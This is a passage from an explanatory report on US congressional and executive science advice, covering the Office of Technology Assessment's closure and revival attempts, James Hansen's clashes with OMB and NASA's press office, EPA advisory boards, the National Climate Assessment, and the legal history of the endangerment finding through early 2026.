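### Slow reports, duplication and cuts at home

The complaint about speed was largely fair. A full study normally took 18 months to two years, almost as long as a Congress, so members who had requested one might have voted on the subject or left office before it arrived. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports too often came out well after decisions had been made.

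Herdman conceded that this sometimes happened, but said his staff issued interim reports or testified on studies in progress when committees asked. The polygraph report also shows that the office could work quickly on a narrow question. But a thorough study with outside panels could not be finished in time for most bills, and shortening it would have sacrificed much of what members valued.

The duplication charge was weaker. Packard told the House that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could "do the same thing", but neither agency agreed. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, said his staff obviously lacked the expertise for most of the office's high-technology reports. GAO was also shrinking, from at least 5,300 people to 3,500. Angela Evans, a director at the Congressional Research Service, said requests for such work had always been a major undertaking for her agency.

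Grassley said that 58 per cent of the office's staff had doctorates in science and technology, whereas only 4 per cent of GAO's staff had a doctorate in any subject. Universities and the National Academies had the knowledge, but they did not work to Congress's timetable or answer to a board of its members.

The Republicans' argument for the cut was political. They wanted to reduce many federal programmes and thought that they should cut their own institution first. Closing the office provided $22 million of the $200 million in savings they were looking for. But Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, so Congress could have kept the whole office without exceeding the limit. Houghton's version would have cost only $15 million. The leaders evidently also wanted to show that Congress could abolish an agency, and this was one of its smallest.

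Gingrich may have had a further motive. Duffany quotes two *Washington Monthly* writers, Paul Glastris and Haley Sweetland Edwards, who say that he "particularly despised" the office because its reports had cast doubt on some conservative ideas. Morgan wrote in 1995 that the office was small and got lost in a political rush to downsize. The two accounts are compatible, since Gingrich may have acted out of resentment while the budget gave members who respected the office a reason to vote against it.

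### Bimber's argument about neutrality

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber studied how the office's relationship with Congress affected its behaviour. He argued that whether politics leads experts to argue for their employer depends on the institution they serve. Many people assume instead that politics gradually corrupts expert bodies in this way.

A president's adviser serves one person, so loyalty is usually the safest strategy. An office that advises Congress serves hundreds of members divided by party, chamber and committee, and any faction might later control its budget. Taking sides would have pleased some members but angered others, so in Bimber's view the office became neutral to survive. Its staff could still have political opinions, but they had good reason to keep them out of the reports.

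The office's early history fits this argument. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that one early director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked the direction he was taking. His successor, Gibbons, stayed for 14 years and kept the office out of controversy wherever he could. Its reputation with both parties improved, and complaints that it worked for Kennedy became less common.

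Neutrality was not enough to keep the office open. This is consistent with Bimber's account, which explains why the office chose neutrality but does not imply that it would always work. Neutrality suits a Congress in which power is spread among many committees. By 1995 the Speaker and his allies had gathered much of that power, and Packard could ask members to vote with their leader. Neutrality is therefore poor protection when one party's leaders take control, which is the kind of political shift most likely to threaten an adviser.

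Some of the office's supporters thought its neutrality had harmed it. Leary reports that they believed many new members and committee chairmen knew little about the office because it had stayed out of politics and dealt with so few of them. Gibbons, by then Clinton's science adviser, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one."

But GAO and the Congressional Research Service were also nonpartisan, and both survived, although GAO lost a large part of its budget. A better explanation is that Congress could do its work without the office. Cato Unbound quotes Bimber as observing that the office had a less formal and established role in making policy than its sister agencies. On 22 June, immediately after the vote on the office, House members discussed giving another $1.1 million to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. A law passed that spring could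 not work without those estimates, whereas Congress could pass any bill without a technology assessment.

Neutrality probably helped the office come close to surviving. Hatch, Grassley, Stevens and Houghton, all Republicans, would have had little reason to defend an agency that worked for the Democrats. If five more senators had changed sides, both chambers would have voted to keep the office in some form, and its opponents would have found it much harder to close.

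### The technology team at the Government Accountability Office

Congress was still using the office's work six years after closing it. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, members of Congress at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction. According to the report, 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people.

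GAO gradually took over part of OTA's role. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study the use of biometric technologies, such as fingerprint recognition, at U.S. borders. It consulted 35 outside experts and published the result in November 2002. By April 2020 it had produced 16 technology assessments, less than one a year on average.

In 2019 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, formed a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team began with 49 staff and planned to grow to 70 by that autumn and eventually to 100 to 140, depending on demand. GAO said in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. The team also writes two-page "Spotlights", including one on AI agents, and advises members and their staff directly. The Spotlights and direct advice address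 the old complaint about speed better than OTA's work usually did.

Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes how OTA's rise and fall influenced the team's design, and suggests that Congress will let the team grow if committees come to rely on it. The team's independence is less certain because it has no bipartisan board of its own, and as of 2020 Congress had given GAO instructions on technology assessment through the reports attached to spending bills, without specific authority in statute.

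GAO's auditing also exposes the team to disputes unrelated to science. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, its head, warned that such a cut would reduce its staff by 63 per cent and force it to curtail its science and technology work. A team inside a large agency is better protected from a campaign aimed only at the team, but attacks on the agency can also harm it.

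In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, that would give the team a basis in law. The commission's second draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studies how government works, had recommended such an adviser in 2019. The academy did not consider reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the job.

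### Parliamentary offices abroad

Several foreign parliaments had copied the American office and kept their own versions after it closed. France founded one in 1983, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990.

The French, British and German offices adapted the model in ways that may have helped them last. French members of parliament write the reports themselves, so some politicians always have a personal interest in the work. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is known mainly for briefings of a few pages, which are quick and cheap to produce. Germany's parliament contracts a research institute to run its office.

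Denmark's Board of Technology, well known for putting technical questions to panels of ordinary citizens, lost its status as a public body in the early 2010s and became a private foundation. The European offices that survived are encouraging examples, but they do not show that a parliamentary office is safe outside the United States. Daniel Schuman and Zachary Graves, who studied how Congress might rebuild its own office, still recommended borrowing methods of public participation from abroad.

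### Attempts at revival

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to restore the office or something like it. In 2004 Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative, proposed $30 million for a new assessment centre within GAO. The House rejected his amendment by 252 votes to 115 (AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004)). In June 2018 it voted down another Democratic attempt (Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018)). A year later the House approved $6 million for the office, but the final law left the money out.

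Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced bills to modernise the office since 2019. His first had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. The 2022 and 2023 versions had 31 and 11, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million.

On 29 October 2026 Takano tried again, this time with a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the bill would amend the 1972 act and rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology. Several of its provisions address weaknesses that contributed to the closure in 1995:

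- Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days.
- The board would try to balance full assessments between requests from the two parties, and the director would publish the figures each year.
- The office would coordinate its work with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication.

Supporters now base their case for reviving OTA largely on AI. The New Republic argues that Congress gets plenty of advice on AI, but that most of it comes from companies and campaigners with something at stake. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* calls OTA the most obvious missing piece among the agencies that support Congress. The explosives study is a good comparison because members again have to judge technical claims by an industry that opposes some of the proposed rules. But AI systems can change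 greatly in the 18 months that a traditional assessment took. A two-week answer would be more timely, but the office could not consult outside panels as thoroughly.

The bill lapses if it does not pass before the Congress ends, and it had only about two months left. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, so a new version might do better in 2027. But in 2007, when Democrats also held both chambers, the Senate's spending committee decided against a separate office because of the cost and gave the work to GAO. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* points out that the 2026 bill does not specify any funding.

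## Climate scientists in US government posts

The members of PSAC and the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment lost their posts when those bodies closed. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, had a career job and kept it through two public quarrels with the White House and three changes of the party in power. He retired in April 2013 after 32 years as director of the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, according to Scientific American's *Why Jim Hansen Stopped Being a Government Scientist*. Civil-service rules protected his job but gave him much less control over the wording of his official testimony, his access to reporters and the money for his field.

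### The 1988 testimony

On 23 June 1988, Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Hansen (1988) reported in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the world was more than 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average. He put the probability that a warming of that size would happen by chance at about 1 per cent, and so claimed "99 percent confidence" that the trend was real.

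Hansen's 99 per cent figure did not cover the cause of the warming. He argued for that separately, on the grounds that the warming was about as large as his climate model predicted and had some of the expected features, such as a cooling upper atmosphere above a warming surface. He also said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, later conflated these points and reported that he was 99 per cent certain that pollution was causing warming, droughts and heat waves.

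Outside the hearing, Hansen told reporters it was "time to stop waffling". This was a bold claim after only a decade of rapid warming, and 25 years later some of his colleagues still thought he had lacked the evidence, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *A climate critic, retiring to gain a stronger voice* (2013). But the warming continued. Within weeks of the testimony, members of Congress introduced bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised international action.

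### The White House edits of 1989

Hansen's official testimony needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. He was told this was because NASA's plans had to be consistent with the president's budget. In *Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science*, Hansen (2007) recalls that OMB had once before made changes that he thought altered his conclusions. A NASA official told him that he could testify as a private citizen in his own words. He did so and noticed no repercussions.

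In 1989, with Bush now president, NASA told him to accept OMB's changes or not testify. He negotiated some of the wording but objected to three additions:

- The climate changes he described were estimates from evolving models and not "reliable predictions".
- Natural processes might account for part of the increase in greenhouse gases.
- Any policy to slow the growth of carbon dioxide should make economic and environmental sense even without the greenhouse effect.

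Hansen agreed to the changes, then faxed Senator Al Gore, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, to suggest that Gore ask him about them. The day before the hearing, Gore accused the White House of censorship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gore Charges Censorship by White House*. At the hearing on 8 May, he asked Hansen why his statement contradicted itself. Hansen replied that he had not written the paragraph about unreliable models (Hansen 1989, *Climate Surprises*). He did not mind officials reviewing what he said about policy, but he objected to "being forced to alter the science".

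OMB's caution had some scientific basis. Hansen told the senators that the sentence about natural processes was correct, though he would not have added it himself, and in 2007 he called it misleading. He was more confident than another witness that droughts would intensify, and he corrected Gore for treating his opinion as the truth. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games*, a column published soon after, said that he had claimed more certainty than the science allowed, but still condemned OMB for putting words in his mouth. That judgement seems right. Hansen's statement already said that it gave his own scientific conclusions and not government policy, so OMB could have sent another witness to disagree with him instead of inserting its doubts in the first person, as if they were his.

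Gore warned that any retaliation would meet "the Congressional equivalent of World War III". So in 1989 Hansen had the protection of both civil-service law and a powerful ally in a Senate that the president's party did not control.

### The press office and the interview

The next serious dispute began in December 2005, under President George W. Bush. A National Public Radio (NPR) programme asked to interview Hansen about climate change. NASA's press office in Washington offered two of his superiors instead, although neither wanted to be interviewed. NPR insisted on Hansen, and on 12 December the press office refused. One press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen gave the interview.

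By then Hansen had also given a widely reported speech in San Francisco, saying that slowing the growth of emissions could still prevent a disastrous rise in sea level. On 15 December ABC News reported his institute's finding that 2005 was the warmest year in a century. The press office told the institute that it now needed the office's approval for all interviews and everything it posted online, and had to give advance notice of talks. The institute had to take down its temperature data, but put them back the next day with permission.

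The restrictions were hard to enforce because some of NASA's career staff did not cooperate. The head of the press office at Goddard Space Flight Center, which oversees the institute, did not think monitoring a scientist was his job and alerted Hansen's supervisors. The centre's director told Hansen that he supported his media appearances but advised him to avoid policy. Hansen then described the restrictions to the *New York Times*, which published the story on 29 January 2006. Within a week NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, promised scientific openness. In March he issued a policy that let scientists speak to the media and barred press officers from changing scientific data.

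Fourteen senators asked NASA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. The inspector general's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that from late 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases. In one case, a scientist proposed announcing that the 2005 ozone hole over Antarctica was the fifth largest on record. The press office instead opened the release by saying that the hole was smaller than in previous years, and reporters then asked the scientist to explain why.

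The investigators found no evidence that NASA had blocked the research itself. Scientists went on publishing in journals and speaking at conferences. Hansen gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, including, eventually, one to NPR. The press office controlled news releases and had much more success with them than with silencing a famous scientist whom reporters could phone directly. A less well-known colleague would have found it harder to get round the office.

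### Who gave the orders

NASA's management at first blamed George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee who had handled NPR's request. The inspector general thought it much more likely that Deutsch had followed orders from Dean Acosta, the press secretary. Acosta and David Mould, the head of public affairs, denied receiving an email that recorded their instructions about monitoring Hansen, but investigators found it on Acosta's computer.

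Deutsch had already resigned in February 2006, after it emerged that he had not finished the degree he listed on his résumé, according to Berger's *Politics of Climate Change On Display at Congressional Hearing* (2007). But two days after the inspector general's report came out, Griffin said Mould, one of Deutsch's superiors, had his "full confidence", SpaceNews reported.

Hansen believed that the pressure came from the White House, which he said had called NASA to object to the publicity. The inspector general found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had directed the press office to play down climate change, but the White House science office never answered requests for further interviews, which weakens this finding. The investigators also learned that in 2003 the press office had cancelled a release about possible damage from hydrogen fuel after consulting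 White House staff. It therefore remains unclear whether the White House was involved in 2005.

### Research money

In his 2007 testimony, Hansen called money the executive's most powerful tool. He argued that a scientist might risk his own career but would find it hard to face colleagues who thought he was damaging their funding. Early in 2006, about a month after the dispute became public, the administration cut NASA's budget for earth science research and analysis by about 20 per cent, backdated to the start of the financial year. NASA still had to pay its permanent staff and maintain its buildings, so Hansen expected the cut to fall mainly on new satellites, contractors, students and young scientists.

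The inspector general found no credible evidence that NASA had used the budget as a punishment. NASA was moving money to President Bush's plans for human spaceflight, and the earth science budget had been falling for years, dropping by about 37 per cent after inflation between the 2001 and 2006 financial years. But the institute's own spending rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006, and its deputy director said that nobody had retaliated against it.

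The spending figures are not conclusive, because NASA can spend an appropriation over several years, so a cut made in 2006 might not show up until later. But the long decline makes retaliation unlikely to be the main cause. It also shows that a government can shrink a scientist's field for reasons unrelated to him, and that his job protection does not prevent this.

### The case against Hansen's advocacy

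In March 2007 a House committee held a hearing on political interference in climate science. Several Republicans said that Hansen had mixed science with politics and that nobody had silenced him. Darrell Issa called him "one of the most googleable people on the face of the Earth".

Mark Souder of Indiana made a better argument, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. He asked how Hansen could separate his personal views from his official ones on the subject NASA paid him to study. Souder said that elected officials answer to voters for climate policy and do not have to let every employee speak in every case. The inspector general partly agreed. Hansen had begun his San Francisco speech by saying that the views were his own, but listeners could still reasonably associate them with NASA, which would have to answer questions about them.

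Souder also said that Roy Spencer, a NASA scientist who disagreed with Hansen about climate change, had resigned because the Clinton administration limited what he could say. Hansen replied that he knew nothing about it. If Souder was right, both parties had restricted climate scientists, which is a good reason to have written rules that apply whatever a scientist's views. NASA had such rules in 2005. They let officials speak for the agency in their own areas of responsibility and gave journalists direct access to them, so the press office broke NASA's policy when it refused NPR.

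Hansen sometimes said things that made him easier to criticize. He had compared the restrictions to Nazi Germany, but told the committee that he regretted this and had changed the comparison to the Soviet Union in the published version. He repeatedly called for trying the most vocal climate change deniers for "crimes against humanity". He also suggested that burning too much fossil fuel might eventually boil the oceans. Daniel Schrag, a Harvard geochemist who was also deeply worried about the climate, said Hansen had overstated that risk.

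From 2009 Hansen used his holidays to join protests against coal and other fossil fuels, and police arrested or cited him about half a dozen times. Some colleagues admired him for it, while others thought he was giving sceptics a reason to question his objectivity.

The charge that James Hansen was an advocate is much stronger for these years than for 1989, when OMB altered his account of the science. In 2005 he was talking about policy too, but the press office was also rewriting the findings of scientists who had given no speeches. NASA did not dismiss him even in his most political period. He told the *New York Times* that some people at the agency would have been happier if the "sideshow" left, but he chose his own departure date. He wanted to help with lawsuits over climate policy, and said that "as a government employee, you can't testify against the government".

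### Robert Watson and the vote in Geneva

Robert Watson had a less secure position. He was a British-born atmospheric chemist who had worked at NASA and in the Clinton White House. In 1997 he became chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations. Its member governments elect the chair. Watson spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions.

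In February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush took office, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The following year the administration declined to nominate him for another term and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri won the election in Geneva in April 2002 by 76 votes to 49.

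The memo shows what ExxonMobil wanted but does not prove that the company changed the administration's mind. Many governments had their own reason to prefer Pachauri, since the panel had never had a chair from a developing country. Watson had no right to stay beyond his term, so his opponents didn't need to dismiss him or find fault with his work.

Replacing Watson did little to soften the panel's conclusions. Its 2001 report, under Watson, called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and its 2007 report, under Pachauri, called it "very likely".

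### The Environmental Protection Agency's science boards

The outside scientists who advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are even easier to replace, because its administrator appoints them. On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first administrator of the agency, issued a directive that barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from its advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years and could not be fully independent of the agency that paid them.

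The concern had some basis, because an adviser who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it. But the directive exempted state, tribal and local governments, and it did not similarly bar people who worked for companies the EPA regulates. It also excluded many of the university scientists who knew most about pollution, since the EPA is a major funder of that research, and some members had to choose between their grant and their seat.

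Scientists and environmental groups sued. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the change. In April the federal appeals court in Washington similarly found, in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, that the agency had not explained why it was departing from federal ethics rules that allowed grant holders to serve. The EPA dropped the ban, but the rulings came more than two years after the directive and did not give the excluded scientists their seats back.

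In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the two main boards, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, more than 40 people in all. Regan said he needed to restore the boards' balance and independence after the directive, and he let the dismissed members apply again. His reason was stronger than Pruitt's, since courts had already found the old selection rule unlawful. But he also removed people whose appointments no court had questioned and made it easier for the next administration to do the same, which it did in January 2025.

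### Losses since January 2025

In 2007 Hansen told Congress that "practically speaking, you cannot fire civil servants". In 2025 thousands of career staff left the agencies that do most of the government's climate research, through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service and much of the government's climate research, dismissed more than 800 probationary employees in late February. They had recently joined or changed jobs, and so lacked full civil-service protection. The agency told them their skills did not fit its current needs. In March, courts ordered the government to reinstate them, but the agency dismissed them again in April after higher courts suspended those orders.

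NASA closed its chief scientist's office in March 2025 and dismissed the chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, a climate specialist. It also ended the lease on the Manhattan building where Hansen had spent his whole career, and the institute's staff had to work from home. By July almost 3,900 NASA employees, about a fifth of the workforce, had agreed to leave. The same month, the EPA announced that it would close its research office. It said its total staff would fall from 16,155 to 12,448, saving about $749 million.

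The official reason for most of these cuts was efficiency. Other agencies also lost staff, and many of those who left NASA did not work on climate, so the totals are weak evidence that the government was singling out climate scientists. More direct evidence came in December 2025, when Russell Vought, the president's budget director, announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a federally funded center in Colorado run by universities. He called it one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism".

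### What Hansen's long tenure produced

Hansen's job security did have scientific value. His institute tracked global temperatures under presidents of both parties, using records that go back to 1880. By 2013, the 19 hottest years in those records had all come after his 1988 testimony. Had he left in 1989, others could have continued the series, but the government would have lost its best-known witness to explain the figures.

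His warnings led to much less federal law. A 1990 act required regular assessments of climate change, and in 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. But when Hansen retired, 25 years after his testimony, Congress had still not passed a general limit on emissions or a carbon tax. It came closest in 2009 with a bill that Hansen opposed because he thought it would bring the government billions of dollars without cutting emissions effectively. He wanted a carbon price whose proceeds went back to the public.

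## Climate reports and legal findings under changing governments

James Hansen could warn Congress about climate change, but he could not make the government publish anything or limit emissions. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 required the government to publish regular reports on climate change, and EPA's 2009 endangerment finding on greenhouse gases required it to limit emissions from new vehicles. The Trump administration stopped work on the next report in April 2025 and repealed the finding in February 2026.

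### The 1990 act and the National Climate Assessment

The act requires an assessment for the president and Congress at least every four years. It must evaluate federal research on global change and its uncertainties, describe effects on areas such as farming, energy, water and health, and project the main trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates the work of several federal agencies, publishes the result as the National Climate Assessment. No one is required to act on the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) lists the act among several laws since the late 1970s that supported climate research without directing any agency to regulate emissions.

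| Edition | Published | President |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2000 | Bill Clinton |
| Second | 2009 | Barack Obama |
| Third | 2014 | Barack Obama |
| Fourth | 2017 and 2018, in two volumes | Donald Trump |
| Fifth | 2023 | Joe Biden |

On a four-year schedule, the government would have published eight editions by 2023. The longest gap between editions came mostly under George W. Bush, whose administration let the November 2004 deadline for the second edition pass and planned to publish 21 reports on separate topics instead. Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California, Saundra Brown Armstrong, ruled that Congress had given the government no discretion over the timing. She ordered it to produce an assessment by 31 May 2008, and it did. The full second edition followed a year later, under Obama.

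The order shows that a court can enforce the duty to report, but only slowly. The 2008 report came three and a half years after the deadline, when Bush had less than eight months left in office.

The Trump administration published the second volume of the fourth National Climate Assessment on 23 November 2018, the day after Thanksgiving, when few people follow the news. Critics took the timing as an attempt to bury it. The volume warned that climate change could cost the American economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century. When reporters asked Trump about the predicted economic damage, he said he did not believe it. But his administration had allowed the assessment to be completed and published as an official government report, even though it contradicted him.

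### The dismissal of the sixth edition's authors

In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the volunteers writing the sixth National Climate Assessment. According to Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026), about 400 people, including economists and tribal leaders as well as climate scientists, received an email that "released" them from their roles because the government was reconsidering the report's scope. NASA had already cancelled a contract with the consulting firm that supported the federal programme that produces the assessment. In July the programme's website, the main public source for all five earlier editions, went offline. An independent site, Climate.us, posted a copy of the fifth.

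The dismissals did not themselves break the four-year rule. The fifth edition came out in November 2023, so the next is due in November 2027, though the programme had been planning to release it in 2028. If the administration misses the deadline, a court could order it to publish an assessment, as Armstrong did in 2007. But the act does not entitle the dismissed authors to write it, so the administration could appoint others who share its views.

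Meanwhile, on 25 August 2026, the programme and the White House science office, OSTP, proposed adding caveats to the inherited fifth edition that call its worst-case projections "implausible" (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, 2026). The caveats concern three scenarios in which greenhouse gases increase greatly for the rest of the century, according to Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). The public had until 9 September to comment. Former leaders of the programme defended the rigour of the original process in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026).

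The criticism of these scenarios has some merit, as many mainstream researchers also consider the highest one unlikely. The world is now building much more renewable power than that scenario assumes. But the fifth edition used a range of scenarios, and a neutral correction would have examined both ends of it. Pacenza and colleagues point out that the proposal adds no caveat to the most optimistic scenario, which assumes very deep emissions cuts and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

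Some of the dismissed authors have continued their work without the government. By October 2026, 175 scientists had published papers in two academic journals. One paper, *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), draws on scholars who had been working on the sixth edition and identifies topics that are ready for a new assessment. The papers keep some of the expertise in use, but they do not fulfil the government's duty under the act, and no agency has to treat them as official.

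### How *Massachusetts v. EPA* created a duty to regulate

The endangerment finding is based on a much older law, section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act. Under this section, quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), EPA's administrator "shall" set new-vehicle emission standards for any air pollutant that "in his judgment" contributes to air pollution which may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. This judgement is largely scientific, but once the administrator has made it, the agency must regulate.

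In October 1999, 19 organisations petitioned EPA to use this section against greenhouse gases. A year earlier, the agency's general counsel had written that EPA had the authority to regulate carbon dioxide. The Bush administration's general counsel disagreed, and EPA refused the petition in August 2003. It argued that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants under the act, and that even if they were, it would not regulate them for policy reasons, including the president's negotiations with other countries.

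Massachusetts and 11 other states challenged the refusal and won in the Supreme Court in 2007 by five votes to four. The act defines an air pollutant as any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, which plainly includes carbon dioxide. The Court also rejected EPA's policy reasons, because under the act the decision depends on whether a pollutant is dangerous, not on diplomacy. EPA could still decline to regulate if it found that greenhouse gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not decide.

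The Court took away EPA's easiest ways of avoiding a decision on whether there was a danger, though it did not order the agency to find one. By then the government had produced a great deal of science on the subject, and an administrator who denied the danger would have had to explain why the government's assessments were wrong. The Bush administration asked for public comments in July 2008 and left the decision to its successor.

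### The 2009 finding

Obama's EPA made the finding on 7 December 2009. The agency concluded that six greenhouse gases together endangered current and future generations, through effects such as heat deaths, worse air quality and rising seas. It also acknowledged contrary evidence, including uncertain short-term benefits for farming. It relied mainly on assessments by the US Global Change Research Program, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. It also used temperature records compiled by Hansen's institute at NASA.

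The finding also dealt with the contribution from vehicles. In 2005 American vehicles produced about 23 per cent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and about 4 per cent of the world's. Only four countries, including the United States, emitted more in total than these vehicles. EPA admitted that it would normally expect a larger share for a local pollutant, but argued that if every small contributor to a global problem were excused, nobody would act.

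Industry groups and several states sued, arguing that EPA had relied on outside assessments instead of its own judgement and had not asked its Science Advisory Board to review the finding. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in 2012. In 2014 the Supreme Court reviewed a related rule and largely stopped EPA from extending its greenhouse gas controls to factories and power plants under two permit programmes, but it left the finding in place. Some members of Congress introduced resolutions and bills to overturn the finding, and others later proposed adding greenhouse gases to the Clean Air Act. None became law, so the finding continued to depend on the agency's reading of a law that does not mention climate change.

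### Why it survived Trump's first term

The first Trump administration opposed most climate regulation but never repealed the finding. In April 2020 it replaced Obama's standards for cars with weaker ones, which required emissions to fall by about 1.5 per cent a year instead of about 5 per cent. The new standards still regulated greenhouse gases under section 202(a), so they rested on the same finding.

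Weakening the standards gave the administration much of what it wanted with less legal risk than reversing the finding. To reverse it, EPA would have had to persuade a court that had already upheld it, most obviously by arguing that the science had changed. But in 2017 and 2018 the same administration reported in its National Climate Assessment that climate change was already doing damage. The duty to publish that assessment therefore probably helped protect EPA's duty to regulate, although no official is known to have given this as the reason for leaving the finding in place.

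Opponents had better legal arguments by Trump's second term. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, without deferring to the agency's. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) also notes how much the Court's membership has changed since 2007.

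### The Climate Working Group

On his first day back in office, Trump gave EPA 30 days to recommend what to do about the finding. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, proposed to repeal it on 29 July 2025. The same day, the Energy Department released a report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which Zeldin cited in support of his plan.

The Climate Working Group had written it. Its five members were the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked them himself, shortly after the White House dismissed the sixth assessment's authors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). All five had criticised mainstream climate science or policy for years. Spencer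 was the former NASA scientist whom a Republican had cited at Hansen's 2007 hearing, and Koonin had been an Energy Department official under Obama.

The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It argued that many climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term increase in the United States, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. It expected warming to do less economic damage than is commonly believed and thought that American emission cuts would affect the climate too little to detect.

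More than 85 climate scientists, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers, responded with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the group of selecting evidence and misrepresenting published research. The National Academies reported separately in September 2025 that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

The members defended their independence in the preface to their report, writing that they had agreed to take part only if no government official edited their work, and that the department had kept to this condition. The department said it wanted to "provide clarity and balance" because earlier official reports had neglected evidence against alarm. Both points have some merit. Hansen had complained in 1989 about officials rewriting his testimony, and nobody seems to have done that to these five. A government can also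 learn from commissioning its critics. But Wright could largely predict the report's conclusions without editing it, because he had chosen five authors with well-known and similar opinions. The case for a dissenting review is also much weaker when the government has just dismissed the people who were writing the main one.

### The lawsuit over the group

In August 2025 two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and balanced membership. The government argued that the Climate Working Group was exempt because its members met only to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee in Massachusetts, rejected that argument on 17 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025).

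The department disbanded the group, but the case continued. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered the release of the group's records (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The records showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times (Smith 2026, *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*). In his final judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the law had applied to the group all along. The department did not deny that it had failed to hold open meetings or assemble a range of views, according to a news report reposted by the International District Energy Association (2026).

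The victory came too late to change how the group worked. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young accepted the disclosure of records as a sufficient remedy for the secrecy. He also dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. So an agency could receive a report from an unlawfully run committee, cite it in a proposal and face no penalty under the act.

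### The rescission of February 2026

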